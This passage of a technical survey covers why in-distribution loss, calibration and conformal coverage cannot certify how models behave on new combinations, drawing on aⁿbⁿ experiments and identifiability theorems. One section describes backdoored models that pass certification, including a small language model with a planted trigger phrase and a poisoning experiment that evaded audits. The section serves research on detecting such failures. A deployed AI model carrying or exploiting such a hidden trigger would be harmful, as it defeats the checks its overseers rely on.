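| square brackets pair up and nest | round brackets pair up and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
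| square brackets pair up | round brackets pair up | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

The third row, which covers the aⁿbⁿ language again, answers the sceptic's objection. The transformer extrapolated best, but its loss was 0.022, compared with 0.019 for both the LSTM and Mamba. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would therefore have ruled out the transformer.

No architecture did best in every language. The transformer did badly in the two languages that required telling odd numbers from even ones, a known weakness of the design, and it often broke the rule there on in-distribution prompts too. In the second row's language, the transformer kept the rule on only 16% of valid prompts and the LSTM kept it on all of them, although their losses were nearly equal (0.039 and 0.037). A likely reason is that the loss averages over every token in strings of up to 256 letters, while the difference between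 odd and even affects only where to stop.

These scores depend on choices in the evaluation. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest rule accuracies, so the figures tend to be favourable. The models also always wrote their most probable next token. When the researchers sampled tokens from the model's probabilities instead, the LSTM did best overall. How well a model extrapolates from an invalid prompt therefore depends on how its tokens are chosen as well as on the probabilities it assigns them.

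Unlike the table of shapes and colours, the aⁿbⁿ language has no designer's answer for the untrained cases, and no rule requires completions to follow the counting rule once the order rule is broken. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that they chose rule extrapolation because it seems desirable, and that they lacked a principle from which it follows. In their small pilot study, 14 people saw three example strings and then completed invalid ones. Their completions of invalid aⁿbⁿ prompts obeyed the counting rule 41.5% of the time. The experiments on models are therefore better evidence that the loss does not determine behaviour on such prompts than that any particular model behaves wrongly.

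### When every prompt has some probability

All of this concerns prompts with probability exactly zero. A critic may reply that a modern language model learns from so much text that hardly any prompt has zero probability. If every string has some probability under p, then only q = p has a KL divergence of zero, so a model with the lowest possible loss would give every completion the same probability as p does.

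A nearly perfect loss does not. Suppose that certain prompts have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, that each has one right completion, and that a model gives this completion a probability of 0.01 instead of 1. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its KL divergence is

10⁻⁶ × ln(1 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

The model almost never gives the right completion after these prompts, but this raises the total loss for a whole string by less than five millionths of a nat. In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, changing the random seed changed the loss per token by about 0.001 nats, over 200 times as much.

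We can also run the calculation backwards to find what a low KL divergence guarantees. No term in the sum over prompts is negative, so the terms for any group of prompts add up to at most the whole KL divergence. If the group has total probability w, and r is the probability that the model gives to the right completion, the average of ln(1/r) over the group is at most KL / w. If the KL divergence is 0.001 nats, the average for prompts that make up a tenth of the data is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical r of at least 99%. For prompts with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, the limit is 1,000, so r could be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Guaranteeing a typical r of one half for these prompts would require a KL divergence below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

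Nobody can check such a figure for real text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL divergence depends on the true probabilities of the data, which are unknown. Developers can estimate only the loss, which also includes the entropy of the data.

Reizinger and colleagues introduced the term ε-non-identifiable for a property of a distribution p that some distribution q lacks even though KL(p ‖ q) is at most ε. Unlike in ordinary non-identifiability, there may be a single best model, but models that fit almost as well can lack the property we care about.

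Reizinger and colleagues' main example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as continuing "France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Peru:" with "Lima". In 2022, Xie and others studied a family of artificial text distributions that are mixtures of hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. They proved that a perfect next-token predictor for these distributions learns in context once the prompt has enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues proved that, for such a distribution p, every ε above zero and every sufficiently large number of examples n, there is a distribution q with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε whose top answer after n examples is wrong.

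The proof builds q from p by changing only the answers to prompts that consist of n examples with separators between them. If p gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, q gives the right answer slightly less than 0.45 and the runner-up slightly more. The top answer is now wrong, but no answer's probability falls much below half its value under p, so each such prompt adds at most about ln 2 (0.69 nats) times its probability to the KL divergence. Under the assumptions on p, each additional example multiplies the probability that a prompt has this layout by at most some constant c below 1. The KL divergence is therefore at most about 0.69 × cⁿ. With c = 0.1 and ten examples, that is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

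This is an existence proof, and q is a contrived model. Because q changes with n, the proof does not produce one model that fails at every number of examples. Real text contains many lists and worked examples, so such prompts may be much more common there than in the artificial distributions. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that low loss cannot fully explain why language models succeed at learning in context. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) has since credited the idea with extending non-identifiability from a model's internal representations to other properties of language models.

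### What a low loss does guarantee

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that approximately minimising the next-token loss makes a model's output hard to tell apart from real data. No recurrent network up to a given size can distinguish the two over a stretch of k tokens. However, the comparison starts from a prompt drawn from the training distribution, so the result doesn't cover prompts that the distribution never produces.

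Chen and colleagues study how often a model gives far too little probability to a good response. For a response y to a prompt x, they take the ratio of its probability in the data to its probability under the model. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio. What they call the coverage profile is the chance that the ratio is at least N, which describes the worst cases. It matters when a developer lets the model try N times and keeps the best attempt, because a response that the model makes thousands of times too rare will probably not turn up in a hundred tries. They prove that

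chance that the ratio is at least N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1), for N of at least e.

With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats for the whole response and N = 1,000, the chance is at most 1.7%. An average can therefore limit how often large errors occur. But the limit applies to responses drawn from the data, so a model could make large errors on every prompt in a set with total probability 10⁻⁶ and still stay within the 1.7%. Chen and colleagues state that they assume the training data already cover the task of interest.

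The average can mislead even on covered tasks. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task. During training, the KL divergence kept improving, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. As a result, the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model from partway through training) with the lowest KL divergence was not the best at finding a right answer when given many attempts.

### The saturation regime

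The idea that models with equal loss can differ in useful ways predates the aⁿbⁿ experiment. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "saturation regime" for the point at which a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so its loss cannot fall further. Much of deep learning theory had dealt with the interpolation regime, in which many models fit the training data perfectly but only some also do well on held-out data. In the saturation regime, many models are perfect on held-out data too. Reizinger and colleagues adopted the term and argued that theorists should turn to this regime.

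Liu and colleagues generated artificial text from processes with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in hidden words, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to do a second task, such as naming a hidden grammatical category in the sentence. They trained one network with 235 million parameters in the ordinary way, and another of the same design with an extra objective meant to worsen its performance on the second task.

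| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has a perfect loss but the worst results. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy on later tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.

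They traced the differences to the training algorithm's inductive bias towards flat minima, which are parameter settings around which the loss changes little. They proved that the random noise in standard training pushes a network along the set of best solutions towards flatter ones. On a third task, the network with ordinary training scored 55.7% and the spoiled one 50.2%. By their measure of sharpness, the spoiled network's minimum was more than twice as sharp.

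This is only indirect evidence about new combinations. The models filled in blanks rather than continuing prompts, and most of the later tasks used text from the training distribution. The models also differed in their representations, not in their predicted probabilities, which is possible because networks with different parameters can compute the same function. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models with a small KL divergence between them but very different representations. Liu and colleagues left systematic out-of-distribution tests to later work.

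It is also hard to say whether any large language model has reached the saturation regime, because nobody knows the entropy of natural text. The argument about prompts with zero probability doesn't assume saturation, because the completions of those prompts have no effect on the expected loss at any level of loss.

### The reply that training prefers simple rules

In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, the network often kept the counting rule after an invalid prompt, although the loss did not favour this. Many researchers would say that training favours simple rules and that a simple rule which fits a lot of data is usually the right one. Reizinger and colleagues cite supporting studies in which neural networks tended to learn functions whose outputs compress well, or learned roughly linear functions before more complicated ones.

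Mészáros and colleagues tried to make the reply precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K. Building on work by Ray Solomonoff, they describe an ideal reasoner that considers every computable explanation of the training data. Before seeing any data, it gives explanation i a weight of 2 to the power −Kᵢ. Ten extra bits of program therefore make an explanation 1,024 times less likely at the start. After seeing the training data D, the reasoner multiplies each weight by the probability that the explanation gave to D and rescales. It then completes a prompt by taking the weighted average of what the explanations predict:

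P(next token | prompt, D) = Σ wᵢ(D) · pᵢ(next token | prompt), with wᵢ(D) proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) · pᵢ(D).

The starting weights affect the completion of an invalid prompt however large D becomes, whereas in Solomonoff's original setting they stop mattering as data accumulate. Two explanations that agree on every possible training string give D the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value. The completion then depends only on the preference for short programs.

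There is evidence that real networks behave somewhat like this reasoner. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities a transformer assigned to strings during training on aⁿbⁿ. It first shifted probability to strings that obeyed the order rule, and only later concentrated it on those that obeyed both rules. The researchers argue that the order rule is the simpler one, which would mean the network learned the simpler rule first.

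As a basis for guarantees, this account has several weaknesses. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can run the ideal reasoner or confirm that a given explanation is the simplest. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Consider two rules for finishing a string once a b has appeared:

- write b's until the string has as many b's as a's;
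- write b's until the string has as many b's as there were a's before the first b.

The two rules agree on every valid string. After abaa, the first writes bb and keeps the counting rule, while the second stops and breaks it. The first rule is shorter in a language with a built-in command for counting letters, but the second may be shorter in a language with a built-in command for the length of the opening run. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two, but for rules this short that amount can easily exceed the difference in their lengths. Goodman used "grue" to make the same objection, that which rule looks simpler depends on the language.

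A network's preferences also need not match program length in any natural language. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertain the next symbol remains when a reader knows only the few symbols before it. Languages with higher local uncertainty were harder for transformers and LSTMs to learn. A preference for local patterns would explain why models learn the order rule in aⁿbⁿ before the counting rule as well as a preference for short programs would, because a model can follow the order rule by looking at the last letter, while the counting rule requires the whole string. The two explanations could still lead to different predictions about other rules.

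We can only find out which rule a network follows by measuring it, and the answer may differ between networks. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions, all with perfect in-distribution accuracy. The training sentences fit two rules, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". The rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that has eaten is asleep", where the first gives "Has the dog that eaten is asleep?" On test sentences of this kind, the networks split into two groups, one following each rule. The paper presents this as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or does not. The aⁿbⁿ results look less clear-cut, since the ordinary runs all fell between 34% and 63%.

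### Measuring the loss on new prompts

A tester who has new prompts with known answers can compute the loss on them directly. The new prompts then no longer have zero weight, but log-likelihood can still rank models wrongly. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

One reason a model can have a low loss and still give wrong outputs is that the loss averages over tokens. A relevant proof concerns transformers that copy a string of binary digits, and it assumes a common way of encoding positions in the text. If such a model correctly and confidently copies every opening stretch of some endless string, then for every sufficiently long stretch there is another string, differing in one digit, that the model copies wrongly. In a very long input, one changed digit has almost no effect on the model's output, so the model writes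 the original string in both cases. If the string has 1,000 digits, and the model gives the changed digit a probability of 0.01 and every other digit a probability of almost 1, the loss on the wrong copy is about 4.6 / 1,000, or 0.0046, which is close to the perfect loss of 0.

Experiments tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, by comparing a row of zeros with a row of zeros that ends in a one. As the rows got longer, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of correctly copying the final one collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy but followed the same trend. The theorem does not give the string length at which a particular model starts to fail.

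The other reason is that the loss mixes accuracy with confidence. For a yes-or-no task, suppose a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of c and is right a fraction A of the time. Its loss is

−A ln c − (1 − A) ln(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with c = 0.8 has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time with c = 0.999 has a loss of 0.69, because its loss on each mistake is almost 7 nats. Selecting the model with the lower loss would therefore mean selecting the less accurate one.

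Veličković and colleagues found such reversals in practice. They trained a transformer to determine whether strings of up to 16 digits contain an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On held-out strings from the training distribution, checkpoints with lower loss almost always scored better (a correlation of −0.94 between loss and score). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower loss tended to score worse. The checkpoint that scored best on these longer strings had one of the highest losses on them. It was also one of the most confident, so its mistakes added heavily to its loss.

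## Calibration: confidence that is right on average and wrong on new combinations

Log-likelihood mixes a model's accuracy with its confidence, whereas calibration compares the two. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Mistakes on new combinations would do less harm if the model were also less confident on those combinations, because users would know which answers to check.

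The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives 400 answers with 60% confidence and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

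A low ECE can be uninformative even in-distribution. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get a near-perfect ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help identify the wrong ones. The paper therefore also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (guessing gives 0.5).

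### One model, several calibration errors

Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. If it gets 90% right in testing, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If it gets every novel composition wrong, the same model has an ECE of 0.9 on those inputs. Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a distribution. If novel compositions make up 5% of the inputs in use, overall accuracy is 85.5% and the ECE is 0.045, which looks like mild overconfidence.

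Adding novel compositions to the test may not expose the problem. If the test has 900 familiar inputs that the model gets right and 100 novel ones that it gets wrong, a constant confidence of 90% again gives an ECE of zero. The tester has to compute the ECE on the novel compositions separately.

How well calibrated a language model appears also depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions at four levels of difficulty. They were underconfident on one of the easier levels, where their average confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%, but overconfident on the hardest.

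### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers. Even for a badly calibrated model, it formally guarantees the coverage, which is the chance that the set contains the right answer.

For 90% coverage, a tester might take 99 examples with known answers that were not used in training. Each example's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The tester uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below this threshold. If the new input is like the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer.

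The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the assumption fails for novel compositions because they can appear as the new input and never among the 99 calibration examples.

Suppose a model uses addition on the table of ten shapes and ten colours, and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.95. Every score on the 19 training pairs is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05 and each set contains only the model's answer. Coverage on those pairs is 100%. If the task is multiplication, coverage on the other 81 pairs is zero, but each set still contains one answer, so the errors can't be detected from the size of the sets.

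Some guarantees hold when the distribution changes, but only if the change is limited. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In such bounds, coverage usually falls by at most this distance. If 5% of inputs become novel compositions, 90% coverage can fall to 85% at worst. If all of them do, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Actual coverage may be much higher than the bound, as it was in the same paper when a language model calibrated on school mathematics was tested on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

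*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes another repair, which gives more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that are more common in deployment. If a kind of input becomes twice as common, its examples get twice the weight. This cannot help with a novel composition, which has no calibration examples to weight. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) instead use unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. Their guarantee also requires the change in distribution to be bounded. In their experiments, the method recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

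Without such a repair, coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. One model's coverage was 96.7% on its original data set and 20.6% on a small demonstration set of records from elsewhere. A confidence threshold can also be too strict for new data. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on one multiple-choice test was so strict on another that two models could not answer any questions. Both studies changed the source of the data rather than holding out combinations.

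### The separation theorem

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) applies the observational-equivalence argument to all such scores. Its theorem covers any quantity that depends only on the inputs, right answers and model outputs on the distribution used for certification. This includes accuracy, calibration error, conformal coverage, the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness) and any combination of them.

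The proof uses a dormant coordinate, an input feature v that is zero throughout the certification distribution. Two models are identical except that the reliable one gives v weight zero and the compromised one gives it weight W. The compromised model's internal score is therefore the reliable model's score plus W × v. While v is zero, the two models give the same outputs and so get the same result on every measure the theorem covers. In deployment, v is sometimes 1, and the compromised model's answers change.

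Shakhovska and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with a logistic model, which converts a score into a probability. They added a column of zeros to the inputs and gave it a weight of 8 in the compromised model. Changing the column's value to 1 multiplies the odds of a positive answer by e⁸, or about 3,000. This raises a 12% probability of a positive answer to 99.8%, so the model is very confident and wrong.

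| Measure | Reliable model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at certification | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Calibration error at certification | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| Conformal coverage at certification | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Accuracy in deployment | 0.824 | 0.409 |

The main text and the supplement agree on these figures. The reported fall in similarity between the two models' weights, from 1 to 0.19, is harder to reproduce. The weights listed for the artificial data imply a similarity of about 0.36 for a planted weight of 8, and a similarity of 0.19 would need a planted weight of about 16. The theorem does not depend on the similarity figure.

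In the demonstration, a column value of 1 is a new part because it never occurs during certification, but the theorem also applies to new combinations. In the table of shapes and colours, the dormant coordinate is (s − 1)(c − 1), the difference between the two rules. The adding model gives it a weight of zero and the multiplying model a weight of 1. If the designer meant multiplication, the model with the extra weight is correct. Comparing a model's weights with a reference therefore helps only if someone knows the reference is correct.

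Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the compromised model requires access to its internal structure, but this follows only if the tester is limited to the certification distribution. A tester who can set v to 1 and run the model will see the difference in its outputs. Access to internals may not be enough either. In another experiment, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data with a planted trigger phrase. Coverage on clean text stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 while the trigger's success rate rose from 39% to 100%. An audit of which words influenced the model's answers also missed the trigger, because it used clean text.

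### Planted differences and ordinary training

The theorem shows that such a pair of models exists. The paper does not claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant coordinate. Ordinary training would not produce the weight of 8. Training updates each weight in a logistic model in proportion to the value of its input, so a weight whose input is always zero stays at its starting value, apart from any shrinkage towards zero.

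A data-poisoning experiment in the same work is closer to real training. The researchers added a rare cue to some of the training messages in one class, and the model learned to rely on it. As they poisoned more messages, coverage with certification on clean data fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, while the attack's success rate rose from 24% to 89%. Training itself produced the hidden difference, but only because the researchers had poisoned the data.

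Smaller differences arise without an attacker. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), one image network scored 98.9% in-distribution and 73.1% on the final test, while another scored 99.8% and 97.9%. These figures measure only accuracy, not whether the networks' confidence fell with it.

### When calibration transfers

Finlay and colleagues tested whether language models stay calibrated on unfamiliar subjects. Their method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. The training reward compares the first figure with the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and the second with whether that answer is right. They trained on 30,000 mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, in which the model states its confidence only once. The table gives the ECE of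 a model with 30 billion parameters, using the second figure for CALIBER.

| Method | Mathematics (in-distribution) | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| CoCA-lite (confidence before reasoning) | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| DCPO-lite (confidence after answering) | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |

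CALIBER's calibration carried over almost perfectly to GPQA, even though the model's accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict when it is likely to fail on a new subject. The calibration did not carry over to SimpleQA, where the model got about 5% of the answers right.

In-distribution ECE did not predict which method would transfer, since CALIBER and CoCA-lite differed by only 0.001. In-distribution AUROC was more useful. It was 0.797 for CALIBER and 0.508 for CoCA-lite, a sign that CoCA-lite gave nearly the same confidence to right and wrong answers. Transfer was harder to predict in a second comparison, which used a model with 7 billion parameters. Swapping CALIBER's two training targets gave a slightly better in-distribution ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and a similar AUROC (0.790 against 0.806), but on SimpleQA the swapped version had an ECE of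 0.529 and the original 0.296.

Other methods also transfer in part. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an error of only 0.08 after a change of language, although its formal guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that learned calibration carried over between similar sets of questions and weakened as the sets became less similar.

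These tests change the subject or language without controlling which combinations are new. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to doing so, with tasks that each combine two of eight skill areas. All 16 models had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. However, Wang did not establish that the pairings were absent from training, and a task with two parts is harder even when the pairing is familiar. A model that gets each of two independent parts right 73% of the time gets both right only 53% of the time. The overconfidence could therefore come from failing to allow for this extra difficulty.

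### Low confidence as a warning

Confidence can also be used to flag answers for a person to check. For this, it only has to drop reliably on new combinations, even if the exact percentages are wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, presents this as the expected behaviour, with a model's uncertainty low inside the training data and high outside it.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that classifiers have no reason to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's confidence reflects how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. And a familiar kind of photograph that shows two known objects can produce low confidence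 because both labels are reasonable.

In tests of 14 image classifiers, alarms based on the classifiers' output scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, they also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images. Larger models with broader training did better, but even the largest made some errors that no method based on its internal features could remove. Most of the out-of-distribution images contained new parts, in the form of new kinds of objects or textures. New combinations could be harder to detect because every part is familiar.

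One proposed remedy is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that more in-distribution data makes the plausible models converge, so the warning fades. This is true when the data fit only one rule, but the training pairs in the table of shapes and colours fit both multiplication and addition. Someone who considers the two rules equally likely will stay certain on the 19 training pairs and evenly split on the other 81, however many examples of the training pairs they see. That split is an ideal warning, but an ensemble of real networks gives it only if some networks learn each rule. If every network learns to add, they will all agree on the wrong answers. Kim and Linzen's networks varied considerably on new combinations, so disagreement might have helped there.

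Using low confidence to flag every new combination would also flag the ones the model handles correctly. This conflicts with the aim of compositional generalisation, because a model should be confident about new combinations it gets right. Li and colleagues found a related problem with a method that trains a network to be uncertain on unusual images. The network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

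A detector can instead check how the parts fit together. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of familiar objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. They scored how well each method separated these from ordinary pictures, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A standard method, based on how confidently a model matches a picture to a known class, scored 90.2 on typical out-of-distribution images but only 54.5 on the rearranged objects. Their method, which compares the arrangement of parts with that in stored training images, scored 94.2 on the rearranged objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, it still accepted 46.4% of the rearranged ones, compared with 95.5% for the standard method.

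## Assumptions that make in-distribution evidence sufficient

Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration cannot separate models that agree on the training distribution. An assumption that rules out all but one of those models closes the gap. In the table of ten shapes and ten colours, suppose we know that each answer is the sum of a number for the shape and a number for the colour:

f(s, c) = g(s) + h(c).

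The 19 training cells then fix the other 81, because

f(s, 1) + f(1, c) − f(1, 1) = g(s) + h(1) + g(1) + h(c) − g(1) − h(1) = f(s, c).

All three terms on the left are training answers. For shape 3 with colour 4 they are 3, 4 and 1, so the missing answer is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6.

If the true rule is multiplication, the right answer is 12, and the same calculation gives the wrong answer for all 81 cells. Someone who assumed a product, g(s) × h(c), would compute f(s, 1) × f(1, c) / f(1, 1) and get 12. The choice between the two assumptions has to come from outside the training data.

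We need to assume that the model is additive, as well as the task. If both are, a model that gets the 19 training cells right must get the other 81 right, so a perfect in-distribution score is enough to certify it. If only the task is additive, a lookup table can get a perfect score and still fail on every other cell. When both are additive, a model that is off by at most ε on every training cell is off by at most 3ε on any other, because the formula combines three training answers.

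### Which cells the training data must contain

An additive rule for this table has 19 free numbers: ten for the shapes and ten for the colours, less one because adding a constant to every g and subtracting it from every h changes nothing. Fewer than 19 cells cannot determine the rule, and even a much larger set may not. Suppose training covers shapes 1 to 5 with colours 1 to 5, and shapes 6 to 10 with colours 6 to 10. That makes 50 cells, and every shape and colour appears five times. Adding any number t to g for shapes 6 to 10 and subtracting it from h for colours 6 to 10 leaves every training answer unchanged but moves all 50 untrained answers up or down by t. Training on one extra cell that links the two blocks, such as shape 1 with colour 6, determines t and therefore the other 49 answers.

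Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives an exact test for gaps of this kind. Each training fact is a linear equation in the unknown numbers, and the data determine an additive law if and only if it is a weighted sum of those equations. Rydel trained small networks that learn a position for each object and a displacement for each of three relations. In the artificial world, the third relation always equals the first followed by the second, but the training facts did not determine this law. Rydel then added one fact that joined the two ends of a known two-step path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the networks with the extra fact answered between 77.4% and 100% of the withheld questions correctly, depending on their depth. Identical copies trained further on only the old facts scored between 2.6% and 10.9%. These networks add displacements by design,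 so the experiment shows how much one well-placed fact can help when the additive form is already given.

### Known ways of combining parts

Addition is a special case. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider any process of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where z₁ to z_K describe the parts, each φ turns one part into an intermediate result, and the composition function C combines the results. Their example is a picture of two simple figures, called sprites. Each φ draws one sprite from its position, shape, size and colour, and C lays one drawing over the other. In training, one sprite stays in a base state while the other varies, which gives the same cross-shaped set as the first row and column of the table.

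Their theorem says that a model which matches f exactly on the training distribution also matches it on every new combination, under these assumptions:

- the model and the true process share the same C, though they may use different φ's;
- every state of every part occurs in training;
- the training examples vary enough to reveal each part's whole contribution;
- the functions are smooth enough to differentiate, and the model's intermediate results agree with the true ones at one starting point.

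The third assumption matters when one sprite can hide another. The front sprite has to move around enough for each pixel of the back sprite to be visible in at least one training picture. If it always covers the same corner of the back sprite, no training picture shows what is in that corner.

The proof replaces the subtraction in the additive formula with derivatives. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂z_k = (∂C/∂φ_k) · (∂φ_k/∂z_k).

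The left side of the equation is how the output changes when one part changes, which the training data show. Because the form of C is known, enough variety in the examples lets us solve for the last factor, the rate at which that part's contribution changes. Adding up those changes from the starting point recovers each φ, and C then gives the output for any combination. If the assumptions hold, an ordinary fit to the data is enough, so training doesn't involve these steps.

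The theorem's strength comes almost entirely from knowing C. If C can be arbitrary, any function has the required form, because each φ can pass its part through unchanged and C can compute the whole function. Calling a task "compositional" therefore rules out no functions unless we specify how the parts combine.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the theorem with two networks of similar size. One drew each sprite separately and combined the drawings with the right C, while the other produced the whole picture at once. The researchers measured each network's R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a model that always outputs the average picture.

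| Network | Training examples | R² in-distribution | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at once | random combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Whole picture at once | cross-shaped set | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate sprites, known C | cross-shaped set | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Separate sprites, known C | cross-shaped set with some positions missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The first row shows that the single network could represent the task, so its failure in the second row comes from what it learned outside the cross. In the last row, the errors appeared exactly where positions were missing from training. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version with partly transparent sprites violated the third and still scored 0.979 on all combinations.

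### Objects without labels

In that experiment, the networks received an exact description of each sprite. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues studied a harder case in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2024), where the model receives only pictures. Their model is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into the picture. The numbers are divided into groups called slots, and each slot is meant to describe one object, including in scenes with new combinations of objects.

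The first of the argument's three stages shows that each slot must hold exactly one object. The paper assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object at a time and that the pixels of one object share information. The result then follows if each pixel the decoder produces depends on at most one slot and the autoencoder reproduces the training pictures perfectly. This stage also requires that every state of every object occurs in training and that the set of training scenes is convex, meaning that it includes every scene between any two of its members. A band along the diagonal meets both requirements, but the cross of 19 cells is not convex.

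Next, the decoder must be additive, meaning it draws each slot separately and sums the drawings. A slot's drawing can't depend on what is in the other slots, so the decoder also draws new combinations correctly. The encoder has no such structure, and perfect reconstruction of the training pictures constrains it only on those pictures. It may therefore encode a new scene incorrectly even if the decoder could draw it.

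Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss. They shuffle slots from two training pictures into a new combination, let the decoder draw it, and penalise the encoder if it fails to recover the shuffled slots. If this term and the reconstruction error are both zero, the theorem guarantees that the whole autoencoder generalises. A developer can measure the term without collecting new pictures, but it proves little on its own, because the encoder could recover the slots perfectly even if the decoder drew the wrong picture. Many practical decoders also use masks to handle overlapping objects, and the masks make the drawing of one slot depend on the others, which breaks additivity.

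### What a model does when nobody builds in the rule

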